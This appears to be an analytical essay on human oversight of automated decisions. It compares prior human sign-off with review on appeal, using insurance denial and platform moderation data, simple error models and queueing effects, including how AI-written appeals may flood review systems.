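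A lighter alternative is to warn people when a prediction is uncertain. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, compare putting a yellow flag on uncertain predictions with hiding them. They prefer the flag on legal grounds, partly because predictions are often less certain for groups with little data, and hiding them would put members of those groups through a separate process. They consider it an open question whether flags improve decisions. A flag would not help Ines, because software using the wrong map may still produce a prediction with high confidence.

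Seeded test cases are promising because they also measure the catch rate. Airports already use them, inserting images of fictitious weapons into the X-rays that security staff examine. One reason is that people overlook what they rarely see. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people searching images missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in half the images, but 30% when they appeared in one in a hundred. Accurate software creates the same conditions because its errors are rare. Kahn and colleagues quote an earlier review that found people made more automation errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

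A platform could slip 50 suspensions it knows to be wrong into a month's queue of 2,000. If employees rejected 20 of them, the estimated catch rate would be 40%, and the true rate would plausibly be between roughly a quarter and just over half. The test cases have to resemble real errors, and the platform must make sure that approving one doesn't lock anybody's account. Some should contain errors that the file doesn't show, as in the bridge case. If employees never catch those, the platform knows it has to ask the courier.

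The evidence is weakest for protecting people who disagree with the machine, because none of these experiments varied that protection. The Platform Work Directive's protection for overseers still seems wise when a company can see every month who works fastest, as Cigna could. But an employee who is safe from dismissal can still fall behind on her quota, so the platform would have to stop counting speed as well.

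### When the machine is right more often

All these remedies depend on the person having something to add. In October 2026, Microsoft AI published a study in which its diagnostic system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the system was right 83% of the time. The physicians were right 36% of the time, although they could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

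If one of these physicians had to approve each of the system's diagnoses and replaced every one she disagreed with, her final diagnoses would be exactly as accurate as those she made alone. If her mistakes were unrelated to the system's, in 100 hard cases she would correct about 6 of its 17 errors and replace about 53 of its 83 correct diagnoses with wrong ones. The study did not test this arrangement, and few doctors would override the system every time they disagreed, but the example shows why independent judgment is not valuable in itself.

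In general, human overrides reduce errors only if the person corrects more wrong recommendations than she spoils right ones. Let *e* be the machine's error rate, *c* the catch rate and *w* the wrongful override rate. For a yes-or-no decision, overrides help if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *w*.

When the machine is more accurate, people have fewer errors to catch and more correct answers they could wrongly override. The table shows the highest wrongful override rate at which people still do not lower overall accuracy.

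| Machine's error rate | If people catch 20% of errors | If people catch 50% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | 4.1% | 10.2% |
| 5% | 1.1% | 2.6% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.5% |

The limits are stricter when there are more than two possible answers, as in a diagnosis, because a doctor can reject a wrong answer and choose another wrong one. In the mammogram experiment, the researchers deliberately made the suggestions less accurate, and the suggestions alone were right in 28 of 40 cases, or 70%. The least experienced radiologists ended up right in about 62% of cases. Only the most experienced, at about 71%, matched the accuracy of the suggestions.

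Wrongly overriding a machine can be disastrous. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

Errors often differ in how much harm they do, which a simple count doesn't reflect. If wrongly suspending a courier does ten times as much harm as wrongly leaving one at work, the limits in the table rise tenfold. With an error rate of 5% and a catch rate of 50%, the employee could then wrongly reject up to 26% of the correct suspensions and still do more good than harm. A person who can only reject adverse decisions may therefore be worth having even when the machine is more accurate. This reasoning doesn't support letting a person overrule the machine in order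 to suspend someone.

A human decision can also serve purposes other than repeating the machine's judgment. A doctor may notice that the patient in the bed is not the one described in the record, or that a symptom developed an hour ago. She can ask whether the patient wants the operation, which even an accurate diagnosis doesn't settle. In Michigan, somebody had to judge whether a claimant meant to cheat. A rule could let the person override the machine on stated grounds, such as a new fact, a mistaken identity or the patient's wishes, and send any other disagreement to a second reviewer. The hospital could then record the grounds for each override and later check who was right. If overrides on one of those grounds were wrong more often than the machine, the hospital could stop accepting that ground.

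## Do people wronged by a machine seek review, and does review put things right?

When an employee must decide before the act, the errors prevented are those the employee catches. Review on request corrects a share of errors equal to the share of wronged people who appeal multiplied by the share of those appeals that succeed. If 40% of wrongly suspended couriers appeal and reviewers reinstate 70% of those, review corrects 28% of the errors. Organisations almost never publish either rate for wrong decisions alone, because they would first have to know which decisions were wrong. They publish appeal and reversal rates for all their adverse decisions, including correct ones, and these rates are easy to misread.

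### Where people drop out

A person wronged by a machine must clear several obstacles before anyone corrects the error, and even if few people drop out at each one, the dropouts add up. If four in five people clear each of six obstacles, only about one in four clears all six.

To seek review, a person first has to know that there was a decision. Software that ranks job applicants can leave somebody out without telling her, and a user whose posts a platform shows to fewer people may think that readers just weren't interested. Even someone who gets a letter about a decision may not be able to tell whether software was involved, as with the benefit claimants in Michigan. Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is meant to remove this obstacle for users of online platforms. A platform that removes or demotes a post or suspends an account has to give the user its reasons and say whether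 it used automated means.

Many people also don't know that they can object. *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), by the American health-policy research organisation KFF, cites a 2023 consumer survey on the right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert. 40% of consumers surveyed believed they had this right, 51% were unsure and 9% thought they did not. Only one in ten insured adults who had a problem with their insurance in the past year had filed a formal appeal.

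People who know they can ask for a review may still not do so. In *The Appeal of Internal Review* (2003), Dave Cowan and Simon Halliday studied homeless people who had not asked for a review after being refused help by one of two English councils. Some had never heard of the right to a review. Others doubted that a council would judge itself fairly, or were too worn out by the first application to start again.

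Deadlines also stop people from appealing. A Medicare Advantage patient has 65 days to appeal a refusal and a marketplace insurance customer has 180, while a British benefit claimant normally has one month to ask for a reconsideration. The DSA allows at least six months. Even an appeal made on time may reach a reviewer who goes along with the first result.

### Insurance denials and benefit appeals

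The fullest figures come from American health insurance. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) covers requests for approval before treatment. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, from the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), examines one type of request, for a place in a nursing facility after a hospital stay. The figures for marketplace plans, which people buy for themselves under the Affordable Care Act, cover bills that insurers refused to pay after treatment. The last row of the table gives approximate figures that British ministers cited around 2020 for Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit.

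| Decisions | Adverse decisions | Contested | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, approval before treatment, 2024 (KFF) | 4.1 million of 52.8 million | 11.5%, or about 470,000 | 80.7% of those contested, or about 380,000 |
| Medicare Advantage, nursing facilities, June 2024 (HHS OIG) | 12% of requests | 18% | 95% of those contested |
| Marketplace plans, in-network bills, 2024 (KFF) | About 85 million | At least 262,982, or 0.3% | About 97,000, or 37% of those contested |
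| British disability benefit, from 2013 | Not separated; 4.2 million decisions, including awards | About 10% of all decisions | About 5% of all decisions |

British officials decided the benefit claims themselves. The insurers use both software and clinicians but do not report the results separately, so none of these rates describes automated decisions alone. For the marketplace plans, KFF reports that 66% of appealed denials were upheld, but the published counts give 63%. The regulator withholds very small numbers, which may explain the difference.

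Customers of marketplace plans appeal far less often than Medicare Advantage patients, but this doesn't mean they leave far more wrongful denials unchallenged. A quarter of the reasons marketplace insurers gave for denials were administrative, such as a duplicate bill or missing information, and only 5% concerned medical necessity. A clinic can often fix an administrative problem by sending a new bill, which doesn't count as an appeal. When an insurer refuses before treatment, the patient also has a doctor who wants to treat her and can file the appeal for her.

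KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) collects the percentages insurers have since published for 2025. The largest insurers reversed 67% of appealed standard denials in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid plans for people on low incomes and 43% in marketplace plans. The fall from 80.7% to 67% in Medicare Advantage may not be a real change, because the newer figure leaves out urgent requests and smaller insurers and weights companies by enrolment. The rules don't require insurers to publish the number of appeals, so a company that reports reversing 0% may have received none.

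It costs an insurer little to reverse nearly every appealed denial, because few patients appeal. Of every 100 patients refused a nursing facility in June 2024, 18 appealed and 17 won, so 83 refusals stood. Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* reports that UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of the nursing-facility denials that patients appealed. Losing appeals gives the company only a weak reason to make better first decisions as long as most patients don't appeal, though this doesn't prove that it refuses people in the hope that they will give up.

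### Complaints to online platforms

Content moderation comes closer to the case of Ines, since software makes most of the decisions. TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, and 94.1% of those removals happened without human review, according to Drecksler (2026), in *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*.

Article 20 of the DSA requires all but small platforms to run a free complaints system. Users whose content a platform has restricted can use it, and so can people who reported a post the platform left up. This second group is unusual, because in most systems nobody has a reason to contest an error in somebody else's favour. If a complaint gives sufficient grounds, the platform must reverse its decision without undue delay.

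Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the reports of the largest platforms for the second half of 2025. The platforms decided 45.3 million complaints and wholly or partly reversed the original decision in 17.7 million of them, or 39.1%. YouTube reversed 9.6%, TikTok 46.2% and the online shop SHEIN 93.5%. The total excludes 17.8 million complaints to Google Search, which reported no outcomes. Over the first two years of the Digital Services Act, platforms reversed 30% of 165 million contested decisions, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

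These totals mix complaints about automated and human decisions. A public database records platforms' reasons for individual decisions and whether they used automation, but it doesn't show which decisions users later contested successfully. The two sources also don't always agree. The European Commission met platforms and national regulators on 2 December 2026 to discuss such inconsistencies and data quality, according to its *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act*.

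TikTok's worldwide figures show how much the percentage depends on the denominator. In the last quarter of 2025 it removed 175.3 million videos, 152.6 million of them by automation, and reinstated 8.4 million, or 4.8% of removals, after further review, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. Neither this 4.8% nor the 46.2% establishes how often TikTok's decisions are wrong.

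### Errors that nobody contests

Appeals data can't establish what share of denials were wrong, because people choose whether to appeal. Of every 100 Medicare Advantage denials in 2024, patients or their doctors contested between 11 and 12, and insurers reversed about 9. Even if every reversal corrected an error and every denial upheld on appeal was right, the insurers' error rate could be anywhere from 9%, if all the uncontested denials were right, to 98%, if they were all wrong.

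In 2023 the families of two dead patients sued UnitedHealth over an algorithm that its subsidiary naviHealth used to predict how long patients would need care. They alleged an error rate of 90%, based on the share of appealed denials that were later reversed. UnitedHealth responded that the tool does not make coverage decisions. The algorithm's overall error rate cannot be determined from that share, because it leaves out denials that nobody appealed. The disagreement over the error rate in *Mathews v. Eldridge* had the same cause.

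A reversal doesn't always prove an error either. KFF points out that the first request may have lacked a document that the doctor supplied on appeal. In that case, the insurer could have been right to refuse based on the file it had, even though the patient needed the treatment.

Finding out whether people who didn't appeal were wronged requires reviewing their cases. When Michigan's unemployment agency reviewed the fraud findings that claimants had not contested, it reversed 70% of them. Michigan was an extreme case, but it shows that not contesting a decision can't be taken as agreement that the decision was correct.

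### Shavell's argument for appeals

The economist Steven Shavell gave the standard defence of relying on the people affected to challenge wrong decisions in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (1995). To reduce errors, a state can spend more on every first decision, or accept some errors at first and let people appeal. Appeals can be cheaper because people often have some idea whether a decision was wrong. If reviewers reverse wrong decisions more often than right ones, people who were wronged have more to gain from appealing than people who were not, and the state pays for a second look only where an error is likely.

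In its simplest form, a person appeals if

*p* × *V* > *k*,

where *p* is her chance of winning, *V* is what she would win and *k* is what the appeal costs her in money, time and trouble. Suppose €1,500 is at stake for a suspended courier, and reviewers reinstate 60% of honest couriers and 10% of those who padded their trips. An appeal is then worth €900 to Ines and €150 to a courier who cheated. At any cost between those two amounts, Ines appeals and the cheat doesn't. Shavell adds that the state can charge a fee or pay a subsidy to move the cost into that range.

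The argument is weaker for small losses. If Ines loses three days' pay (€150), an appeal is worth €90 to her. She will drop it if it takes her two days of unpaid work, even though she is in the right and would probably win.

It also assumes that appealing costs everyone about the same. An honest courier who reads the platform's language badly may face a cost of €1,000, while a cheat with a lawyer in the family faces one of €100. In that case, only the cheat appeals. Reviewers must also be able to tell honest people from cheats. If an insurer reverses 99.7% of contested denials, almost everyone who appeals wins, so winning depends almost entirely on managing to appeal.

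### Who appeals in practice

One of the few tests of Shavell's prediction combines two sources on Medicare Advantage. The inspector general had experts read the records for a random sample of 250 denials that 15 large insurers issued in the first week of June 2019. The experts concluded that the insurers should have approved 13% of the requests because they met Medicare's rules. According to KFF, patients and doctors appealed 7.5% of denials that year and won more than 80% of those appeals.

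About 13 of every 100 denials were wrong, and insurers reversed about 6. If all 6 were among the 13, nearly half of the wronged patients appealed and won, while fewer than 2% of those rightly refused appealed. That would strongly support Shavell. But insurers probably reversed some denials because of new documents rather than errors, in which case fewer of the wronged patients appealed. The sample was also small, so the true error rate could have been anywhere from about 9% to 18%. On the central estimate, at least half of the errors went uncorrected, even though doctors could file appeals.

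Other evidence suggests that some people are less likely than others to seek review. In a 2023 survey by the Commonwealth Fund, an American health foundation, fewer than half of the people who received a medical bill they thought was wrong challenged it. The most common reason for not challenging a bill was not knowing that they could, and people on low incomes gave this reason especially often.

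Manasi Deshpande and Yue Li found in *Who Is Screened Out?* (2019) that when the US government closed local offices that helped people apply for disability benefits, applications in the surrounding areas fell by 10% but the number of people who received benefits fell by 16%. The extra difficulty therefore discouraged eligible people more than ineligible ones, whereas a well-chosen obstacle should do the reverse. The effect was largest for people with little education and those with moderately severe conditions. The study covered first applications, but an appeal requires similar paperwork from similar people.

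Statistical models commonly help set the property tax valuations that people contest. Carlos Avenancio-León and Troup Howard found in *The Assessment Gap* (2022) that local governments in the US overvalue the homes of Black and Hispanic owners relative to the market. Yet in Cook County, which includes Chicago, minority owners were less likely to appeal and less likely to win if they did, and they received smaller reductions when they won. A county that corrected its model using only successful appeals would learn most about the errors affecting owners who appeal and win more often.

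Wronged people seem to appeal more often than others when they know the facts and have help, as patients do with their doctors. Without help, the burden of appealing can deter the people with the best cases. An organisation can reduce that burden by filling in the form with information it already has, accepting appeals by telephone, or paying for advisers like the drivers' union staff in Washington State.

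### Independent reviewers

The reviewer should not be defending her own earlier decision. Under American federal rules for employers' health plans, which marketplace plans also follow, the person who decides an appeal can't be the one who made the first decision or that person's subordinate, and she must not defer to the earlier result. Colorado's act, by contrast, lets the agent who refused Dana review her own refusal.

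In Medicare Advantage, an insurer that upholds its own denial must send the case to an independent reviewer, even if the patient doesn't ask. The inspector general, cited by KFF, suggests that this may make insurers examine first appeals more carefully, which could help explain why they reverse more denials in Medicare Advantage than in Medicaid or marketplace plans. But it can't be the whole explanation, because UnitedHealth reversed 81% of contested denials in its Medicaid plans, which have no such automatic step. And within Medicare Advantage, where all insurers face the same rule, they reversed 36% of contested denials for long-term care hospitals and 43% for rehabilitation facilities, according to the hospital association AHA.

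The automatic step matters because few people take a second step on their own. Marketplace customers must request outside review, and in 2024 they did so in about 4% of the cases they had lost, or at least 5,881 times, according to KFF.

### Reviewers without the evidence

Under Article 21 of the DSA, users in the EU can take a dispute to a certified body outside the platform at little or no cost. In the second half of 2025 they submitted 14,989 disputes, about one for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided. Maynard counts 7,770 outcomes, and 6,641 of them (85.5%) went against the platform.

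Most of these users may have won by default, so their wins are weaker evidence against the platforms' own reviews than they appear. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026) explains that the centre asks the platform for the disputed content and, if nothing arrives within 30 days, may decide for the user without having seen it. The centre made 10,285 decisions in that year, and 7,378 of them were defaults. In the other 2,907 cases, its staff could examine the content, and they overturned 1,714 of the platforms' decisions, or 59%.

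The newest figures, from Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026), are higher. From October 2025 to September 2026, the centre received 43,000 disputes and overturned 74% of the decisions it could review. It asked Google for more than 850 pieces of content in that period and received two.

Evidence is most often missing in disputes over account suspensions, the cases most like Ines's. By March 2026 the centre had accepted more than 5,000 of these disputes but had seen the relevant content in fewer than 150. It overturned the suspension in about 35% of those, well below its usual rate. The centre saw too few cases to show how many suspensions were wrong, particularly since the platforms decided which content to send.

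A default win may also change nothing, because the decisions of these bodies don't bind platforms. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports figures from User Rights, the Berlin dispute body where two of them work. TikTok handled the content as User Rights recommended in almost 90% of cases, and Meta in around 13%. The share of users who got what they asked for was 69% at TikTok and below 7% at Meta. User Rights has an interest in platforms following its decisions, but the gap between two companies under the same law is large enough to take seriously. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* reports the European Commission's separate preliminary finding that Meta's own system for challenging moderation decisions breaks the DSA.

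If a platform can't find the post that led to a suspension, it has good reason to lift the suspension, since nobody can show that it was justified. A binding rule requiring this would turn default decisions into corrections and give platforms a reason to keep their records in order.

### Can software do the reviewing?

The DSA requires platforms to decide complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means". The rule still allows a platform to have a model sort complaints and propose an answer to each, which an employee then approves. Such a review has the same weaknesses as any other human sign-off on a machine's recommendation.

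Running the same model again on the same data is worthless as a review. For Ines's trips, it would find the same two extra kilometres. A second program could help if it used different evidence, such as the city's list of road closures. It could restore her account within seconds, and she would have no reason to complain that a machine had done it.

It therefore makes sense to let software grant an appeal but leave every refusal to a person. California's insurance law suggests the same one-sided rule for first decisions. A platform would also have to check a sample of the appeals its software granted, because cheats would soon learn which excuses the program accepts.

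### When software writes the appeal

People can also use AI to appeal. A chatbot can explain a refusal in plain language, find the relevant rule and draft a letter in minutes, which removes several obstacles for people with little time or education. American companies such as Claimable and Counterforce Health already offer this to patients. Claimable said in 2025 that it won more than 80% of its appeals. But Medicare Advantage insurers reversed their refusals in 80.7% of all appeals in 2024, so Claimable's success rate alone doesn't show that its software writes better appeals than people do. If the software helps, it may be mainly by encouraging appeals from people who would otherwise have given up.

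Cheap appeals also weaken the filter in Shavell's argument. If an appeal costs €10 instead of €200, it becomes worthwhile for the courier who cheated and stands to gain €150 from it on average. In *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert found a similar effect in job applications on Freelancer.com, where employers valued letters tailored to the job until AI made them easy to produce. Their model implies that if written applications no longer reveal anything about ability, employers hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. If AI made appeals just as easy to write, reviewers could no longer take a detailed, well-argued appeal as a sign of a genuine grievance.

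Suppose, as in the earlier example of 10,000 suspensions, that 300 of 500 wronged couriers and 700 others appeal, and reviewers have 500 hours. If they spend half an hour on each file and recognise 90% of the errors, they reinstate 270 wronged couriers. Suppose AI then raises the number of appeals to 450 from wronged couriers and 4,750 from others. With the same 500 hours, reviewers have less than six minutes per file. If they recognise only half of the errors at that speed, they reinstate 225 wronged couriers, so more appeals have led to fewer corrections. With just over five times the staff, they could again spend half an hour on each file and reinstate 405.

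There are signs of such pressure, though it is hard to say how much comes from AI. Appeals Centre Europe received nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025 and has since more than doubled its team of reviewers. In the meantime it also began accepting disputes about Instagram and about suspended accounts, which could explain much of the growth.

Article 23 of the DSA requires platforms to stop processing complaints, for a reasonable period and after a warning, from users who frequently file manifestly unfounded ones. According to Maynard, the largest platforms reported 1.65 million such suspensions in the second half of 2025, 1.52 million of them at YouTube. Suspensions save reviewers' time, but if the same faulty model keeps flagging someone and the platform keeps rejecting their complaints, that person could lose the right to complain because of the platform's errors.

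AI-written appeals can also contain made-up information. In a homeless man's case against a council over housing, his barrister cited five court rulings that did not exist. She denied using AI, but the High Court in London concluded in 2025 that she had either used it or cited fake cases deliberately. If reviewers have to check every reference, the extra work offsets some of the time the software saved the person appealing.

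Asking for facts instead of arguments can make an appeal form harder to flood. Ines would only need to tick "the map was wrong", mark the place and attach a photograph of the barrier. A chatbot could help her do that, but a longer letter would give her no advantage. The platform could also compare her answer with those of other couriers on the same route.

Reviewers can use AI as well. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) argues that general-purpose AI could let courts, legislators and the public search large government records at much lower cost and find the assumptions a decision depends on. In appeals, such a tool could group 5,000 letters by the fact they dispute and show a reviewer that 40 of them mention the same bridge. She could then check the bridge once, with the city, before deciding any of those 40 appeals.

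## Which form corrects more when decisions run into the millions?

A simple model combines the catch rate, the appeal rate and the reversal rate to give the number of errors each form of human decision leaves uncorrected. Suppose software proposes *N* adverse decisions and a share *e* of them are wrong.

With a prior human decision, people catch a share *c* of the wrong proposals. They also override a share *f* of the right ones, which is the wrongful override rate (*w* in the earlier formula). The errors left are the wrong proposals they approve plus the right ones they reject:

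*N* × [*e* × (1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*) × *f*].

With review on request, every proposal takes effect. A share *a* of the wronged people appeal, and a share *r* of those appeals succeed. If reviewers never reverse a right decision, the errors left are

*N* × *e* × (1 − *a* × *r*).

With no human at all there would be *N* × *e* errors. Subtracting each total from that number gives the errors each form removes, and a prior decision removes more if

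*e* × *c* − (1 − *e*) × *f* > *e* × *a* × *r*.

### One million decisions

The rates in this example are hypothetical. A platform's software proposes 1,000,000 adverse decisions in a year, and 5% of them are wrong. If employees decide each case before the platform acts, they catch 30% of the wrong proposals and override 1% of the right ones, spending five minutes on each case. If employees instead review decisions only on appeal, 10% of the wrongly refused people appeal, and 80% of those who appeal win. Appeals also come from 0.5% of the people rightly refused, and each appeal takes an hour to review.

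| | Prior human decision | Review on request |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions stopped or reversed | 15,000 | 4,000 |
| Right decisions overturned | 9,500 | 0 (assumed) |
| Errors left | 44,500 | 46,000 |
| Staff hours | about 83,300 | 9,750 |
| Net errors removed per 1,000 hours | 66 | 410 |

Review on appeal corrects about six times as many errors per hour as human decision before the act, but slightly fewer in total. The assumption that reviewers make no mistakes has little effect here. If a tenth of the 4,750 people who appealed after being rightly refused had won, review would have left 46,475 errors instead of 46,000.

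The two totals contain different kinds of error. Under a prior decision, 35,000 people are wrongly refused and 9,500 get something they should not have. Under review, all 46,000 remaining errors are wrong refusals. Counting only the people who are wronged therefore widens the gap from 1,500 to 11,000.

Instead of paying for either form, the platform might do better to reduce the errors in the software's first decisions. Schwartz (2009) raised this alternative to appeals in *A Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"*, a reply to Shavell's defence of them. If better map data cut the software's error rate from 5% to 4.5%, the platform would avoid 5,000 errors, more than review corrects and almost as many as the prior decision removes on balance. Review in the example takes only about six full-time employees, so the platform would have to find out whether improving the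 map would cost less.

### What changes the result

Dividing the condition by *e* simplifies it. At an error rate of 5%, a prior decision leaves fewer errors than review on appeal if *c* − 19*f* > *a* × *r*. There are 19 right proposals for every wrong one, so each percentage point of wrongful overrides cancels 19 points of the catch rate.

| Change to the example | Errors left by prior decision | Errors left by review |
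|---|---|---|
| None | 44,500 | 46,000 |
| 1% of wronged people appeal | 44,500 | 49,600 |
| 40% of wronged people appeal | 44,500 | 34,000 |
| Employees catch 20% of errors | 49,500 | 46,000 |
| Employees catch 50% of errors | 34,500 | 46,000 |
| Employees override 0.2% of right proposals | 36,900 | 46,000 |
| Employees override 2% of right proposals | 54,000 | 46,000 |
| Software is wrong 1% of the time | 16,900 | 9,200 |

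The ranking in the example is fragile. It reverses if the appeal rate rises above about 14%, the catch rate falls below 27%, or the wrongful override rate rises above roughly 1.2%. In two rows of the table, the employees add more errors than they remove. At an override rate of 2%, they leave 54,000 errors, compared with 50,000 from the software alone. When the software is wrong only 1% of the time, they increase the number of errors from 10,000 to 16,900. A human decision before the act is therefore most useful with bad software, and review on appeal loses less of its value as the software improves.

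An average appeal rate can also hide large differences between groups. *Fairness Drift* (2026), a study of property tax valuations in Cook County, finds that appeals and the reductions owners win rise steeply with the value of the home. An overall appeal rate of 10% could mean 18% among wealthier people and 2% among poorer ones. In that study, appeals did not undo the fairness gains from a better valuation model, which is another reason to improve the first decision.

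### Ten times as many decisions

Now suppose the software proposes 10,000,000 decisions and the platform hires no more employees. If the employees must decide every case, they have 30 seconds for each.

*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites research on patent examiners whose promotions reduced the hours they had for each application. The examiners searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less often valid.

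Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, give a formula for this relationship, in which each extra minute of checking catches fewer errors than the one before and some errors escape however long the reviewer looks. Adapted to the catch rate after *t* minutes, it is

*c*(*t*) = *c*max × [1 − exp(−*k* × *t*)],

where *c*max is the highest catch rate that more time could achieve and *k* measures the reviewer's skill. If *c*max is 40% and employees catch 30% in five minutes, they catch only about 5% in half a minute. They would stop 26,000 wrong decisions and approve 474,000. If they still overrode 1% of the right proposals, they would overturn 95,000 of those, and the platform would make fewer errors without them.

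Reviewers may also stop checking some files altogether. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, this is a rational response to a queue, because every minute on one file delays all the others. A reviewer skips any file whose chance of being wrong is below a threshold, and the threshold rises as her time becomes scarcer. In one of their simulations, the threshold rose from about 11% to 33% as risky files became more common and the team got busier. The threshold also depends on how much an undetected error costs. If a wrong suspension costs Ines €1,500 and the platform nothing, a platform that considers only its own costs will set the threshold too high.

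Employees could instead insist on five minutes for each proposal, but nine million proposals would then be waiting at the end of the year. Couriers would keep working in the meantime, but patients who need approval for treatment would not get it. *SARC* (2026), a design for controlling AI agents, treats an act as refused if no operator can answer before the act becomes irreversible. That is a sensible default for deleting a database, but a patient's request for treatment should be approved if nobody answers in time.

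Under review on request, the tenfold increase produces 97,500 appeals a year. Reviewers with 9,750 hours can decide a tenth of them. The backlog grows by 87,750 in the first year, and someone who appeals at the end of that year will wait nine years. Even if the platform gave reviewers all 83,300 hours, the backlog would grow by about 14,000 appeals each year, adding two months to the wait.

Waits become long well before appeals exceed capacity. In Bartolucci and Vivo's queueing formula, the average wait is proportional to *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*), where *ρ* is the share of the reviewers' time that incoming work takes up. Raising *ρ* from 80% to 95% makes the average wait nearly five times as long, and at 100% the wait has no limit.

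Waits also lengthen when some cases take far more time than others, and valid appeals may be the slow ones. *Reviewing the Reviewer* (2026) examined 27 appeals on an e-commerce platform. Reviewers took an average of 4.9 investigative steps in the cases they overturned and 2.0 in the rest. The sample is tiny, but the result is plausible, since confirming that a bridge was closed takes longer than rereading the same map. Rewarding reviewers for the number of appeals they close would discourage this extra investigation.

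If a platform uses both forms, rushing the decisions made before the act can overload the review on appeal, because people appeal some of the errors that employees miss. Bartolucci and Vivo simulate work in which a person checks an AI's draft in half an hour and 15% of drafts later return for lengthy repairs. The average task takes 0.85 hours of human time, compared with one hour by hand. People still wait longer for the AI-assisted work, unless the team working by hand would have been busy more than about 76% of the time.

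### What outsiders can see

A prior decision that has become a formality looks the same from outside as a careful one, since both arrive on time with an employee's name on them. The platform's own figures may even improve. In the example, employees stop 26,000 wrong decisions instead of 15,000, while the number they miss rises from 35,000 to 474,000. Naito makes the general point that an institution responds to the errors it detects, and that undetected errors can multiply without any signal as volume grows.

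Records of approvals do not help much in answering this question. *Who Approved This?* (2026) examined how two engineers at a financial technology start-up approved code written by AI agents. One engineer said that in an approval, an agent reads the code, a person checks its findings, and a person then decides. The platform recorded only "approved", even when the approval was conditional, and two changes went through although nobody had met their conditions.

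A queue is much easier to see, because people who are waiting complain and a court or regulator can count them. British employment tribunals had a record 70,000 open single claims in the summer of 2026, after new claims rose by 28% and the number resolved fell by 6%, according to Young (2026), in *Employment tribunal backlog hits record 70,000 single claims*. These tribunals mostly hear complaints about employers rather than software, but their backlog is public. Guy and Tomlinson (2026), in *Rising Caseloads in Judicial Review*, also report record backlogs in tribunals that hear appeals against public bodies, and the Scottish Information Commissioner's *Commissioner warns of FOI risk following 83% rise in appeals* describes a similar increase in disputes over access to information.

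AI may be adding to these queues without any increase in wrong decisions. A Labour Party caseworker told The Guardian that half of the emails the party received were written with AI in some way (cited in Kommersant, 2026), and researchers have begun to speak of "agentic flooding". How much AI contributes is uncertain. In *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims*, the news site Scottish Legal News reports judges' warnings that AI makes claims more numerous and complex, but in *Employment Judges Say AI May Complicate Claims as UK Reports Savings* (EconoTimes, 2026), judges describe the evidence on complexity as anecdotal.

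Outsiders can also learn something about the first decisions from successful appeals. *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, by Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison of Meta (2026), shows that reversals set a minimum for the number of wrong decisions, no matter who chooses to appeal. Suppose a platform promises that at most 3% of its removals will be wrong, then removes 1,000,000 posts and reverses 47,000 of those removals. At least 4.7% of the removals were wrong, unless some of the reversals were mistakes or favours. More than 36% of the reversals would have to be mistakes or favours for the platform to have kept its promise.

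The minimum can be far below the real error rate. In the million-decision example, it would be 0.4% when the real rate is 5%. A queue lowers it further, because reviewers have not yet reached most of the appeals that will succeed. Agarwal and colleagues also point out that the EU's Digital Services Act does not require platforms to set a target in advance, so outsiders often have nothing to compare the minimum with.

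### How long the wait lasts

In the model, a wrong suspension counts as corrected whether it lasted an hour or a year. Suppose a wrongly suspended courier who never gets her account back loses 90 days of work before she finds another job. The 15,000 couriers protected by a prior human decision keep all 90 days of work, or 1.35 million days in total. If an appeal takes 30 days and the suspension stays in force during that time, the 4,000 who win keep 60 days each, or 240,000 days in total.

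Per hour of staff time, review on appeal still saves more days of work than a human decision before the act, about 25 compared with 16. But review loses this advantage if appeals take longer than about 50 days. If an appeal takes 90 days, winning it saves the courier no working time, and the courier can only hope for back pay. A growing queue can therefore stop review from preventing any lost work, even when reviewers decide every appeal correctly.

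### Errors that thousands of people share

The model also treats errors as if each had its own cause, but many errors can share one, as happened at HMRC, Britain's tax authority, in 2025. HMRC used Home Office travel records to find parents who had supposedly left the country but were still claiming child benefit, and it opened 23,794 enquiries between August and October. At first it stopped payments immediately and without warning, according to the British parliament's Public Accounts Committee.

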